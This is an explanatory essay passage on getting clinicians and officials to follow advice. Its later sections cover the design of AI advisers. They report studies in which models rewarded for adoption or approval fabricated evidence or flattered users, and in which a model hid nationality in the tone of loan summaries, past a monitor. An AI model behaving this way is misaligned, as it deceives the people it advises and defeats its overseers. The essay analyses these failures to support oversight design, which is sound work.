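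One reason for the small gains is that clinicians often don't use the software. In *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) reviewed studies of its use and found a pooled rate of 34.2%, according to the blog Healthcare Economist. Only about one in eight otherwise suitable studies had reported how often clinicians used the software, so most researchers who found a weak effect could not tell whether clinicians had rejected the advice or never looked at it.

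Kwan and colleagues also looked for features that went with larger gains. Systems that made clinicians record a reason for declining the advice gained 4.8 points more than the others, and systems that let them carry out the advice from the same screen gained 4.4 points more. Systems designed to reduce alert fatigue gained only 1.7 points more, which could easily be chance. Smaller studies reported larger effects, perhaps because researchers can give a few clinics more help, or because small studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published.

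### Giving a reason and seeing how others do

A clinician who prescribes antibiotics from habit may agree with every reminder and carry on prescribing. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* describes a trial of three ways to change this habit among 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, all of whom received education about the guidelines. The first used the record system to show clinicians other treatments. The second prompted them to type a justification for each antibiotic. The third was a monthly email comparing a clinician's rate of needless prescribing with that of the best performers. Some clinicians received more than one of these, and the researchers adjusted for that.

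| Strategy | Needless prescribing at the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with controls | A year after it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education only (controls) | 24.1% | 13.1% | – | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points | 8.8% |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points | 6.3% |

Prescribing nearly halved even among the controls, which left less room for the remedies to reduce it further. The controls may have responded to the education or to being in a study, and CIDRAP mentions a long-term decline. Justification and peer comparison had statistically significant effects, but suggested alternatives did not.

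A year after the interventions ended, only the peer comparison group was still prescribing significantly less than the controls. The researchers suggest that clinicians quickly notice when a prompt disappears from the screen, whereas the peer comparison emails may have led them to see careful prescribing as part of their self-image. The effect of peer comparison doesn't always last, though. In *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses*, prescribing fell from 35.2% to 23.0% across 29 practices while clinicians received education and peer comparison feedback. In the 14 months after the feedback stopped, the rate was 28.9%, so about half of the improvement was lost.

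Requiring people to justify a rejection in writing still lets them reject advice when they have good reason. A clinician who has heard crackles in a patient's lungs can type "crackles" in a few seconds and prescribe, and her note gives the clinic information the software didn't have. A clinician who has no reason has to recognize that she doesn't have one.

A harsher version adds a threat. *Reducing care overuse in older patients using professional norms and accountability* (2024) reports a trial with 371 clinicians at 60 American practices. The trial targeted three kinds of overuse, including PSA tests, which screen for prostate cancer, in men aged 76 and over. HealthDay's *Doctor 'Alert' Warnings Helped One Health System Reduce Unnecessary Tests* quotes the alert: "You are ordering a test that no guideline recommends." The alert also warned that if the doctor gave no justification, the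 unnecessary test would be noted in the health record. PSA testing fell by 9% and needless urine testing in women by almost 6%. According to HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025), the improvement in urine testing lasted after the alerts stopped, but the improvement in PSA testing did not.

Some people would call these alerts and emails manipulative even though nothing about them is hidden. Debra Goff, a specialist in antibiotic use who wasn't involved in the Boston and Los Angeles trial, told CIDRAP that it succeeded partly because "public shaming works". A doctor who withholds an antibiotic to avoid looking bad is responding to concern about her reputation rather than to a fact about the child she is treating. On Klenk's account, the email is manipulative if its designers compared her with the best performers only because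 that gets more compliance.

The comparison can also mislead, because a clinician who sees only the best performers' rates may conclude she is worse than most colleagues when she is about average. Showing her the full range would correct that, but it might weaken the effect, since comparisons with average peers did little in the Cochrane review. The email is easier to defend if the lower rate is better for patients and she can explain an unusual caseload without being penalised.

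### Default orders

Changing a default order can shift behaviour far more than any of these strategies. It addresses habit and lack of time, because the clinician gets the recommended order unless she changes it. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* covers nine changes of default in hospitals, and all nine moved orders in the intended direction. In one, doctors were supposed to order a platelet count after a blood transfusion, and the share of patients for whom they did so rose from 7% to 59.4% after the change. It fell back to 7.5% when the researchers reversed the default, which is strong evidence that the default caused the rise. Several of the other studies had weaker designs.

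The reversal also suggests that the doctors had learned nothing. They ordered the test while it was the default on the form and stopped when it wasn't, so a wrong default would probably have influenced them about as much as a right one.

*Surgeons' Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* reports interviews with 16 surgeons whose hospital had lowered the default from 30 doses to 12. None knew about the change. Ten had since written at least one prescription for 12 doses, and some of these wrongly believed they hadn't. Some said it was easier to accept the default than to override it, while others trusted it as a sign of what was appropriate.

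If manipulation is hidden influence, this default looks manipulative, though the old default of 30 may have been an equally hidden influence on the surgeons. The hospital could have announced the change and explained why it made it. In a 2015 experiment by Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues on preferences for end-of-life care, telling people about a default did not significantly weaken its effect. If defaults keep most of their effect when people know about them, a hospital gains little by keeping quiet about them. Disclosure also lets a surgeon object that 12 doses are too few after a particular operation.

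### Helping patients decide

Motivational interviewing can help when a patient, or a patient's mother, needs to change her mind. In this style of counselling, the clinician asks about her reasons for and against a change and helps her talk through them instead of arguing with her. It suits people who feel torn or who resist being told what to do. Lundahl and colleagues (2013) pooled 48 trials in medical settings and found that it raised the odds of a good result by 55%. If 40% of patients would have succeeded without the counselling, about 51% would succeed with it.

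The effect of motivational interviewing depends on the behaviour. In a 2019 Cochrane review of 37 trials on smoking, Lindson and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether it helps people quit. A counsellor can still use the method after admitting that she hopes the patient will stop smoking. It becomes more questionable if she claims to be neutral while drawing out only reasons to quit.

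A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that sets out a patient's options, the chances of each outcome, and questions she might ask herself about what matters to her. Stacey and colleagues' 2024 update of the Cochrane review of these aids covered 209 trials with 107,698 participants. Patients who used an aid scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point knowledge test. They were almost twice as likely to judge the risks accurately and 75% more likely to make a choice that matched their values.

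Decision aids often reduce the use of a treatment or test. In the 2017 version of the review, people who used an aid were 12% less likely to choose PSA screening, but people with diabetes who used one were more likely to start a new medicine. Someone who measured success by uptake would count the first result as a failure and the second as a success, although the aids may have worked equally well in both cases.

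Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation to 100 patients and 60 accept. If they all understood the options, 20 of those 60 would decline, and 10 of the 40 who declined would accept. A perfect decision aid would therefore lower uptake from 60 to 50, but 30 more patients would get the treatment they would want if informed. Whether the operation is right depends on how each patient weighs pain, risk and time in hospital, so it was not the correct advice for all 100. A system rewarded for adherence would learn to omit the decision aid because the aid lowers uptake.

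Good information can also bring patients closer to the guideline. A 2015 Cochrane review by Coxeter and colleagues found that helping doctors and patients decide together about antibiotics for coughs, colds and similar infections reduced antibiotic use from 47% to 29%, without making patients less satisfied. The effect was probably this large because so much of the prescribing came from doctors guessing what patients wanted and patients overestimating what the drugs could do. In the case of the coughing child, going through a one-page sheet with the mother may do more to prevent an unnecessary prescription than showing the clinician another red alert.

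### Comparing the strategies

The table gives the typical gain in recommended care. For decision aids, which aim at something else, it gives the gain in knowledge.

| Strategy | Main obstacle it addresses | Typical gain | Would it work if fully disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and feedback | Not knowing one's own record | 2.7 points (median), 6.2 (weighted mean) | Yes |
| Outreach visits | Missing knowledge, doubts | 5.6 points | Yes |
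| Local opinion leaders | Doubts, local custom | 10.8 points | Yes, if the leader is sincere |
| Paper reminders | Forgetting | 6.8 points, alone or with other strategies | Yes |
| On-screen decision support | Forgetting, missing knowledge | 5.8 points | Yes |
| Written justification | Habit | 7.0 points, one trial | Yes, but it applies pressure |
| Peer comparison | Habit, local custom | 5.2 points, one trial | Yes, but some call it shaming |
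| Default orders | Habit, lack of time | 52 points, one study | Probably, but contested when unannounced |
| Motivational interviewing | Mixed feelings | About 11 points from a base of 40% | Yes, if the counsellor admits her aim |
| Decision aids | Missing knowledge, unclear values | 12 points out of 100 on a knowledge test | Yes |

The figures are not a reliable ranking of the strategies, because they come from different clinicians, practices and decades, and the reviewers calculated them in different ways. Comparing medians makes opinion leaders look four times as effective as feedback, but using the weighted mean for feedback makes them look less than twice as effective.

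Most of the gains are modest because each strategy addresses only some of the reasons people don't follow advice. In the typical comparison group in Kwan and colleagues' review, about 39 of every 100 patients received the recommended care and 61 did not. If forgetting caused 30% of those omissions, it would account for about 18 patients. If clinicians used the reminder software a third of the time, and the reminder worked whenever they read it, it would help about six of those patients. That is close to the 5.8-point gain in the trials. To help many more patients, the clinic would have to get clinicians to use the software more often and also address the causes of the other 43 omissions.

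Combining strategies should therefore help, and some evidence suggests it does. Raudasoja, Parpia and colleagues reviewed 140 trials that tried to reduce tests and treatments of little value in *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* (2025). Educating clinicians reduced their use by about 10%, feedback by 13%, and the two together by 23%, roughly the sum of the separate effects. Educating both clinicians and patients reduced it by about 30%. However, only the combination of clinician education and feedback had evidence of moderate certainty, and the ranges for the others were wide.

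The gains vary partly because starting levels differ. If 95% of patients already receive a treatment, no strategy can add more than five percentage points. The gains also vary with how much control the clinician has, as the diabetes result from West Yorkshire suggests. Much of the variation remains unexplained. In Kwan and colleagues' review, a quarter of the trials reported gains of between 10 and 62 points, and the results were no less scattered after adjusting for the starting level and for whether the patients were children. Nobody can yet predict with confidence which strategy will give a particular clinic one of the large gains.

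Small gains can still be worthwhile because many of these strategies cost little to repeat. After the West Yorkshire trial, researchers adapted its feedback reports to target opioid prescribing and sent them to 316 practices. Ivers and Foy report that about 15,000 fewer patients received opioids, with the largest reduction among people over 75.

### How well nudges work outside journals

Published trials may exaggerate even these gains. The clearest evidence comes from nudges, many of which governments have tested at large scale. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers 126 trials by two American nudge units, including the unpublished ones, with 23 million people in total. The average nudge raised the target behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a set of trials from academic journals.

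They attribute about 70% of this gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Suppose a nudge adds 1.4 points, but each trial is so small that its result is typically off by three points in either direction. A result must then be at least about six points to be statistically significant. If journals accept only those results, the published average will be about seven points, five times the true effect, even if every researcher reports honestly. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in the nudges.

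Researchers have since argued about whether nudges work at all. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 200 academic studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is small to medium, along with signs of publication bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same studies with a method that corrects for this bias, and the average fell to 0.04, with an uncertainty range that included zero. They concluded that the studies provide no evidence that nudges work on average, though the effects varied so much that some may well work.

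The nudge units' results make it hard to accept either extreme. Selective publication can't explain their average effect of 1.4 points, because DellaVigna and Linos included every trial, and with 23 million people the average is clearly above zero. But it is far smaller than a reader of the journals would have expected. The average also combines many kinds of nudge. Both sides of the dispute found that changing how options are arranged, which includes setting defaults, had larger average effects than changing how they are described, although even the larger effects were uncertain after correction.

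*Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes nudges in a record system meant to stop doctors overtreating older people with diabetes. One of them put the recommended drugs at the top of the list. A pilot at two clinics improved adherence to the guideline by about 5.1 points, but the full randomised trial found no effect. Clinicians at those two clinics had helped refine the tools, so they may have been more willing to use them than clinicians elsewhere. A developer who tests an AI adviser only on volunteers could similarly overestimate how often other people will follow its advice.

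### Getting officials to use evidence

Researchers have run far fewer trials on officials than on doctors. The most encouraging is the second experiment by Hjort and colleagues, who invited randomly chosen Brazilian mayors to a short session about research on reminder letters for taxpayers. Attending made a mayor's municipality about 10 percentage points, or a third, more likely to send such letters. The session addressed a simple lack of knowledge, and did so openly, by telling mayors what the research had found.

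The policy was easy to adopt because a letter costs little, fits the work of an existing tax office, and serves an aim that most mayors share. The same session would probably have raised adoption less for a preschool programme that needed new staff and a larger budget. Knowing the result is often not enough, since American cities adopted only 27% of the nudges they had tested themselves.

Officials can also learn to judge evidence better. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen ran a trial in Pakistan that trained some civil servants to tell cause from correlation and gave others unrelated training. The first group became willing to pay more for the results of randomised trials and less for correlations, and were more likely to support a deworming policy after seeing evidence from a trial. This kind of training doesn't push officials towards any particular policy, and it should make them easier to persuade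 with good evidence and harder to mislead. But choosing a policy during a training course doesn't mean that a programme will reach children.

A simpler method is to present the evidence in a form that busy people can use. Toma and Bell found that US policymakers valued a programme only 3.3% more when its impact was 10% larger. They tested two aids. One showed two programmes side by side, and the other converted the total cost into an annual cost per person affected. With these aids, a 10% larger impact raised the policymakers' valuation by about 5.3%. There was nothing to conceal, because the aids added no argument for either programme.

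These methods don't make anyone responsible for sending the letter. The record of the American cities suggests but doesn't prove that the best remedy is to build the change into an existing routine, as hospitals do with default orders. This is cheap and easy to announce. A finance department that wants its new wording to outlast the trial could put it in the template for next year's tax bill, with a note on who chose it and why, so that the next clerk can keep it or argue for changing it.

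## Designing AI advisers that earn adoption openly

Most of these strategies change the clinic or tax office where the adviser is used. A developer can also change the adviser itself, starting with what it shows on the screen. A new screen can increase adherence by helping people tell good advice from bad, or only by getting them to follow more advice, whether or not it is good.

### Letting people adjust the answer

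People who would reject an algorithm outright may accept it if they can change its answer. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to forecast how high-school students had ranked on a maths test, and paid them more for accurate forecasts. Participants could use a statistical model that they knew missed by 17.5 percentile points on average.

In the first experiment, 32% of people chose the model when they had to take its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten points. In the second, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts and about 70% when they could. Changing the limit from ten points to five or two made almost no difference.

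People who could adjust the model also forecast better, apparently because they stayed close to a model that was better than they were, more than because they adjusted it well. In the third experiment, those who chose to adjust within ten points missed by 17.9 points on average, about the same as those who left the model alone (18.2). Those who adjusted freely missed by 20.3, and those who ignored the model missed by 24.5. People chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

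A two-point limit gives people almost no say, so a developer who only wanted adherence could add a control that has almost no effect. This could be dangerous in a clinic. In the earlier example, the system put the chance of a bacterial infection at 5%, the crackles raised it to 17%, and prescribing was the right choice above 9%. A clinician who could move the estimate by only two points could raise it only to 7%, which is still below the threshold for prescribing. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that tight limits may do harm when the forecaster has important information that the algorithm lacks. An honest control would let the clinician enter the crackles and see a new estimate, or override the original estimate completely.

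### Track records and explanations

Seeing an adviser's track record can put people off a good adviser, as the earlier experiments on algorithm aversion found, even though it should help them decide how far to trust it. Letting people adjust the model may reduce this reaction. In the third forecasting experiment, participants learned how far off their first ten forecasts were before choosing a method for the next ten. More than 80% in every group still chose to use the model in some way.

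A clinician can't judge from a system's average error whether to believe a particular alert. The average may give her a reason to follow the system more often, but it doesn't show whether the system tends to fail with infants or with children who have asthma. A record of its errors for each type of patient would be more useful for deciding which alerts to believe, but Dietvorst and colleagues didn't test one.

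Explanations have had discouraging results so far, though they seem like a natural remedy because they give a clinician reasons to check instead of a bare verdict. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment and Chanda and colleagues' study of physicians, people seem to have treated supporting material as a sign of quality instead of using it to find errors, so it may have made wrong advice more convincing too.

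An explanation helps users tell right advice from wrong only if it is harder to produce for wrong advice, or if users can check it. Vyonne Njeri, for example, could check the alert about a baby's fast heartbeat by listening to the heartbeat herself.

### Asking for the user's judgement first

A clinician who makes a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can compare the two. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) discusses an earlier experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would violate the terms of their pretrial release. People did best when they made their own prediction first, then saw an algorithm's and could revise theirs. But in 36% of cases the person's first prediction was more accurate than the algorithm's, and in about a third of those cases, seeing the algorithm's prediction made the person's final one worse.

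People probably follow advice more closely when they see it before making their own judgment. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw the model's forecast first and could depart from it freely gave forecasts that differed from it by 8.2 points on average, compared with 18.7 points for people who forecast without seeing it.

Asking people to judge before they see the advice may also protect their independence less over time. In Noti and Chen's experiment, one group always made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's. They almost stopped predicting a risk of zero, a figure the algorithm never gave. People without advice predicted zero in 10.5% of cases, and were more accurate than usual when they did. The first group had learned to imitate the algorithm before seeing its answer, and had largely given up a prediction that people make relatively well without advice.

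### Giving advice only when it helps

The experiment was designed mainly to test selective advice. Its 1,096 participants each made predictions about 50 defendants. For some participants, a second program decided when to show the algorithm's prediction. Noti and Chen had trained this program on 6,250 predictions by earlier participants to recognise when the algorithm's prediction was likely to be more accurate than the person's. The score in the table is 1 minus the squared error, so a perfect forecaster would get 1.

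| When people saw the algorithm's prediction | Score | Advice accepted exactly | Rated high-risk but kept the terms | Rated low-risk but broke the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| At random | 0.755 | 68.3% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.781 | 73.5% | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| Whenever it really was closer | 0.825 | 72.3% | 19.6% | 37.5% |

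*The last two columns are shares of the defendants who kept the terms and of those who broke them.*

People who were shown the advice at random accepted it more than twice as often as people who always saw it, but their predictions were slightly worse. Noti and Chen call this greater response to rarer advice a scarcity effect. The program did better because it picked better moments to show the advice. It decided correctly whether to show the advice 74% of the time.

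Here the program did much of the discerning for people and changed which mistakes they made. They wrongly rated fewer harmless defendants as high-risk, but missed more than half of those who went on to break the terms. A court might not want that trade-off, which the overall score doesn't show. In every group, the mistakes were also harsher on Black defendants than on white ones, though the disparity was smaller than in the algorithm's own mistakes.

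*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested selective advice from a language model. The researchers gave 455 people eight personal-finance decisions, with advice from Claude Sonnet 4.5. One group got advice every time. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two of the middle decisions.

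Everyone got advice on the last two decisions. People who considered themselves financial experts accepted 53.3% of it if the AI had sometimes been silent earlier, and 38.2% if it hadn't. Among everyone else, acceptance was slightly lower if the AI had sometimes been silent (68.1%, compared with 73.4%), but that difference could easily be chance.

This result is mainly about compliance. All the advice was sound, and each question had two good answers, so someone could accept the advice by swapping one good answer for another. Wolczynski and colleagues report exploratory evidence that the self-rated experts accepted more advice when it would improve their decision. But the researchers had chosen at random when the AI stayed silent, so the experts became more receptive to an AI that only seemed to be selective. An adviser rewarded for acceptance could learn to create the same impression.

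### A rule for when to advise

*The Value of AI Advice* gives a rule for deciding when advice is worth the interruption. In simplified form, the system should advise someone who disagrees with it only if

*a* × (expected loss from her answer − expected loss from the advice) > *c*,

where *a* is the chance that she accepts the advice and *c* is the cost of the effort she spends weighing it.

Suppose the system is 80% sure that the child's infection is viral, and the clinician has entered an antibiotic. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a needless antibiotic and a missed bacterial infection are equally bad. The antibiotic would be wrong 80% of the time and the system's advice 20%, so switching avoids 0.6 mistakes on average. If considering ten such alerts is as bad as making one mistake, *c* is 0.1. The system should show this alert to a clinician who accepts half of such alerts, because 0.5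 × 0.6 = 0.3 is more than *c*, but not to one who accepts only a tenth, because 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 is less.

Chen and colleagues apply a similar idea to chains of decisions by giving the adviser a fixed penalty for each piece of advice. They prove that the adviser then gives advice only where advising well from that point on would improve on leaving the person alone by at least the penalty. In a simple computer game, it mostly advised a reckless player near walls and a cautious player where there were stars to collect.

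The players were simulated, as were the experts in *The Value of AI Advice*. In one of its simulations, the expert was right 83% of the time and the AI 78%. Advice on every case made the expert's results worse, even when weighing it took no effort, while selective advice either helped or did no harm. But *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) found that a system should advise people on every case if they judge advice perfectly and without effort. So the argument for selective advice depends on people misjudging advice or needing effort to weigh it.

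### How silence can steer people

Under this rule, a clinician who rejects nearly all advice gets no warning about a mistake that would trigger an alert for a more receptive colleague, even though the potential harm to the child is the same.

Withholding alerts can also mislead her. Suppose 30 of her 100 antibiotic prescriptions are needless, and the system flags 24 of these and none of the needed ones. Only 6 of the 76 unflagged prescriptions are needless, or about 8%, so she learns to assume that a prescription without an alert is probably fine. The developer then makes the system withhold half of the alerts because she would probably ignore them. Now 18 of the 88 unflagged prescriptions are needless, or about 20%. If nobody tells her about the change, she will be too confident in the unflagged prescriptions.

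An AI adviser can also steer an expert by choosing which true information to show. The system in *The Value of AI Advice* learns to give advice that is both accurate and convincing. When one simulated expert was almost certain of every heart disease diagnosis but right for only 60% of women, the system learned to offer advice that was more accurate and more confident. It based its confidence figures on how often each rule had been right, so they were not inflated. But it still selected what the expert saw partly for its power to convince.

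A more open screen would distinguish "checked, no concern" from "not checked" and "alert held back", and would let the clinician open held-back alerts and choose how often she is interrupted. Chen and colleagues' method can compute a policy for every size of penalty at once, or for a budget such as three pieces of advice per task. These ideas still need testing with real users.

Noti and Chen also kept the program that estimates risk separate from the program that decides when to show the estimate. They point out that a developer can then train the risk program for accuracy alone, instead of letting it learn biased estimates that influence people.

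### What to reward

Each possible reward for an adviser invites a different failure.

| Reward for | Failure it invites | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct advice that people misuse or can't carry out | In McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring experiment, tailored advice led to better decisions than the most accurate rule |
| Calibration | Vague advice, such as the same average risk for every child | Follows from the definition |
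| The user's later endorsement | Flattery, and changing what the user wants | Models rewarded for simulated users' approval learned to encourage harmful behaviour in some of them |
| Adoption | Pressure, false confidence and invented evidence | Models rewarded for changing a simulated juror's mind fabricated more |
| Final outcome | Deception in support of good advice | Inflated confidence improved people's answers, but a direct test with language models is missing |

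Rewarding AI advisers for accuracy and calibration does the most to remove the incentive to manipulate. A developer can reward both with the squared-error score that Noti and Chen used, which is highest when the system's estimate is informative and the system reports it honestly. A system that estimates an 80% chance of a viral infection has an expected score of 0.84 if it displays 80%, and 0.81 if it displays 97%.

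Noti and Chen also report a score of 1 minus the absolute error. Training on that score would reward exaggeration, because the same system would average 0.68 for displaying 80% and 0.80 for displaying 100%.

The system should also forecast something that the user can't change, such as whether the infection is viral. If it forecasts whether the clinician will prescribe, it can raise its score by influencing the clinician to make the forecast come true. Scoring numerical forecasts also doesn't restrict what else the system says, so developers would still need something like Wei and colleagues' penalties on misaligned persuasion, or training on rules like those in Anthropic's constitution.

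Accurate advice can still fail in use, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet showed for plans that people abandon halfway, so accuracy alone is not enough to judge an adviser. Asking users weeks later whether they are glad they followed the advice can also mislead, because they may be glad for the wrong reasons, like patients who wanted a needless antibiotic and got it. The adviser may also have changed the standards by which they judge it.

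An AI adviser might flatter people less if evaluators saw the simulated outcome of its actions before rating its advice, as Liang and colleagues propose. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) warn in *MONA* that such ratings bring back the incentive to influence outcomes in ways that the evaluators don't notice.

### Counting outcomes but not changes of mind

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to reward a system for outcomes without giving it a reason to manipulate people. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to specify what that part should be and deliberately acting on it can easily damage it.

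Suppose the alert system can also book a follow-up visit. It can then affect the child's health in two ways:

alert → clinician's beliefs → prescription → child's health → reward

booking → follow-up visit → child's health → reward

An ordinary reward for outcomes gives the system credit for the effects an alert has by changing the clinician's beliefs, as well as for its other effects. A path-specific objective excludes the effects that come through her beliefs. To calculate the reward, the developer replaces her actual beliefs with the ones she would have had if the system had done something neutral, such as showing no alert.

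Suppose she starts out 40% sure that the infection is viral and intends to prescribe an antibiotic. The alert raises this to 80%, so she withholds the antibiotic and the child avoids a rash. Under the path-specific objective, the developer calculates the reward as if she had stayed at 40% and prescribed, so the alert adds nothing to the reward. An alert that cites an invented study adds nothing either, so training does not favour it. The follow-up visit still counts towards the reward.

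The drawback is serious because most good advice works by changing beliefs. The system gets no credit for explaining clearly, showing a helpful chart or correcting a misunderstanding, so it may never learn to do these things. The developer could instead treat only the clinician's values as delicate and give the system credit for changing her beliefs about the child. The system would then get credit for good explanations, but also for convincing falsehoods.

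Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their idea only in simulations. In one, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. The path-specific agent takes the long way round, though it would use the short path if the person had fallen in by accident.

The other simulation modelled a system that recommends articles. When the researchers treated users' preferences as delicate, those preferences changed more slowly and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. The preferences still changed because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw, so even random recommendations had some effect. An adviser with no incentive to change people's minds may therefore still do so as a side effect.

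The developer also has to estimate what the person would have believed without the advice. When the interaction runs over several steps, experiments can't determine this without further assumptions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest one shortcut, which is to hold the belief at its starting value. For a single alert, an interface that asks for the clinician's judgement first would already have recorded that value.

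### Approving each step

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for later rewards, so an adviser could learn to flatter a clinician on Monday because she then accepts more alerts on Friday. Under MONA, each step receives only its immediate reward plus an overseer's rating of how useful the step is likely to be, which the overseer gives without seeing the results. The flattery on Monday is then rewarded only if the overseer approves of it.

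In one test, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decide on each loan using only its summary. They invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with suspicion. A program that looked for references to nationality missed this. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

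An adviser could likewise slant a decision with an early message that contains no false statements. MONA works only if the overseer's approval does not depend on results. When the researchers based approval on the decisions of a separate, fixed model that read the summaries, the hidden signals returned.

MONA helps less with a single alert, because a lie that works immediately needs no long-term plan. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say MONA can't fix flattery within one answer, and the system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer. The clinician shouldn't be the overseer of her own alerts, because approving an alert would then be nearly the same as accepting it.

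MONA also limits what the adviser can learn about explaining itself. If an unfamiliar chart would help clinicians but the overseer can't see why, the overseer gives it a low rating and training discourages the adviser from using it. In January 2025, the researchers did not recommend MONA for existing systems, because they thought the risks were still limited. They tested it on coding, loan decisions and a simple grid game, but not on advice to people.

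### Checking the adviser in use

Every reward has a weakness, so a clinic also needs to watch how the adviser behaves. The following checks are proposals, and no one knows how well they would catch a manipulative adviser.

Clinics should record how often clinicians follow the AI's advice, but developers should keep this adherence data out of training. Managers need to know whether clinicians act on the alerts, as Penda's managers did when they coached clinicians in Kenya. Keeping the data out of training is not enough, though, because a developer who builds ten versions and releases the one with the highest adherence has still selected for persuasion. If adherence rises after an update but accuracy doesn't, someone should find out why.

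The clinic should also compare stated confidence with actual accuracy for each group of users. Suppose the system displays 80% confidence on 100 alerts to reluctant clinicians and 100 alerts to trusting ones. It is right on 70 of the alerts to reluctant clinicians and 90 of those to trusting ones. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so it looks well calibrated, but it overstates its confidence to the people who are hardest to persuade. Small groups need extra checks. If an adviser misleads only 2% of its users, as Williams and colleagues' model did, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 with those users.

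Finally, experts should review rejected advice to see how often the rejection was justified. The Kenyan panel did a similar review but had only the clinicians' notes, so asking for a short written reason for each rejection would also help reviewers.

The reviewers should also check the advice that clinicians accept. Suppose they find that 30 of 100 rejections were warranted one year, and only 5 of 100 the next. The system may be giving less bad advice, in which case the reviewers should find fewer mistakes in the accepted advice. Or clinicians may have stopped objecting even when they have good reasons to, in which case the reviewers should find more.
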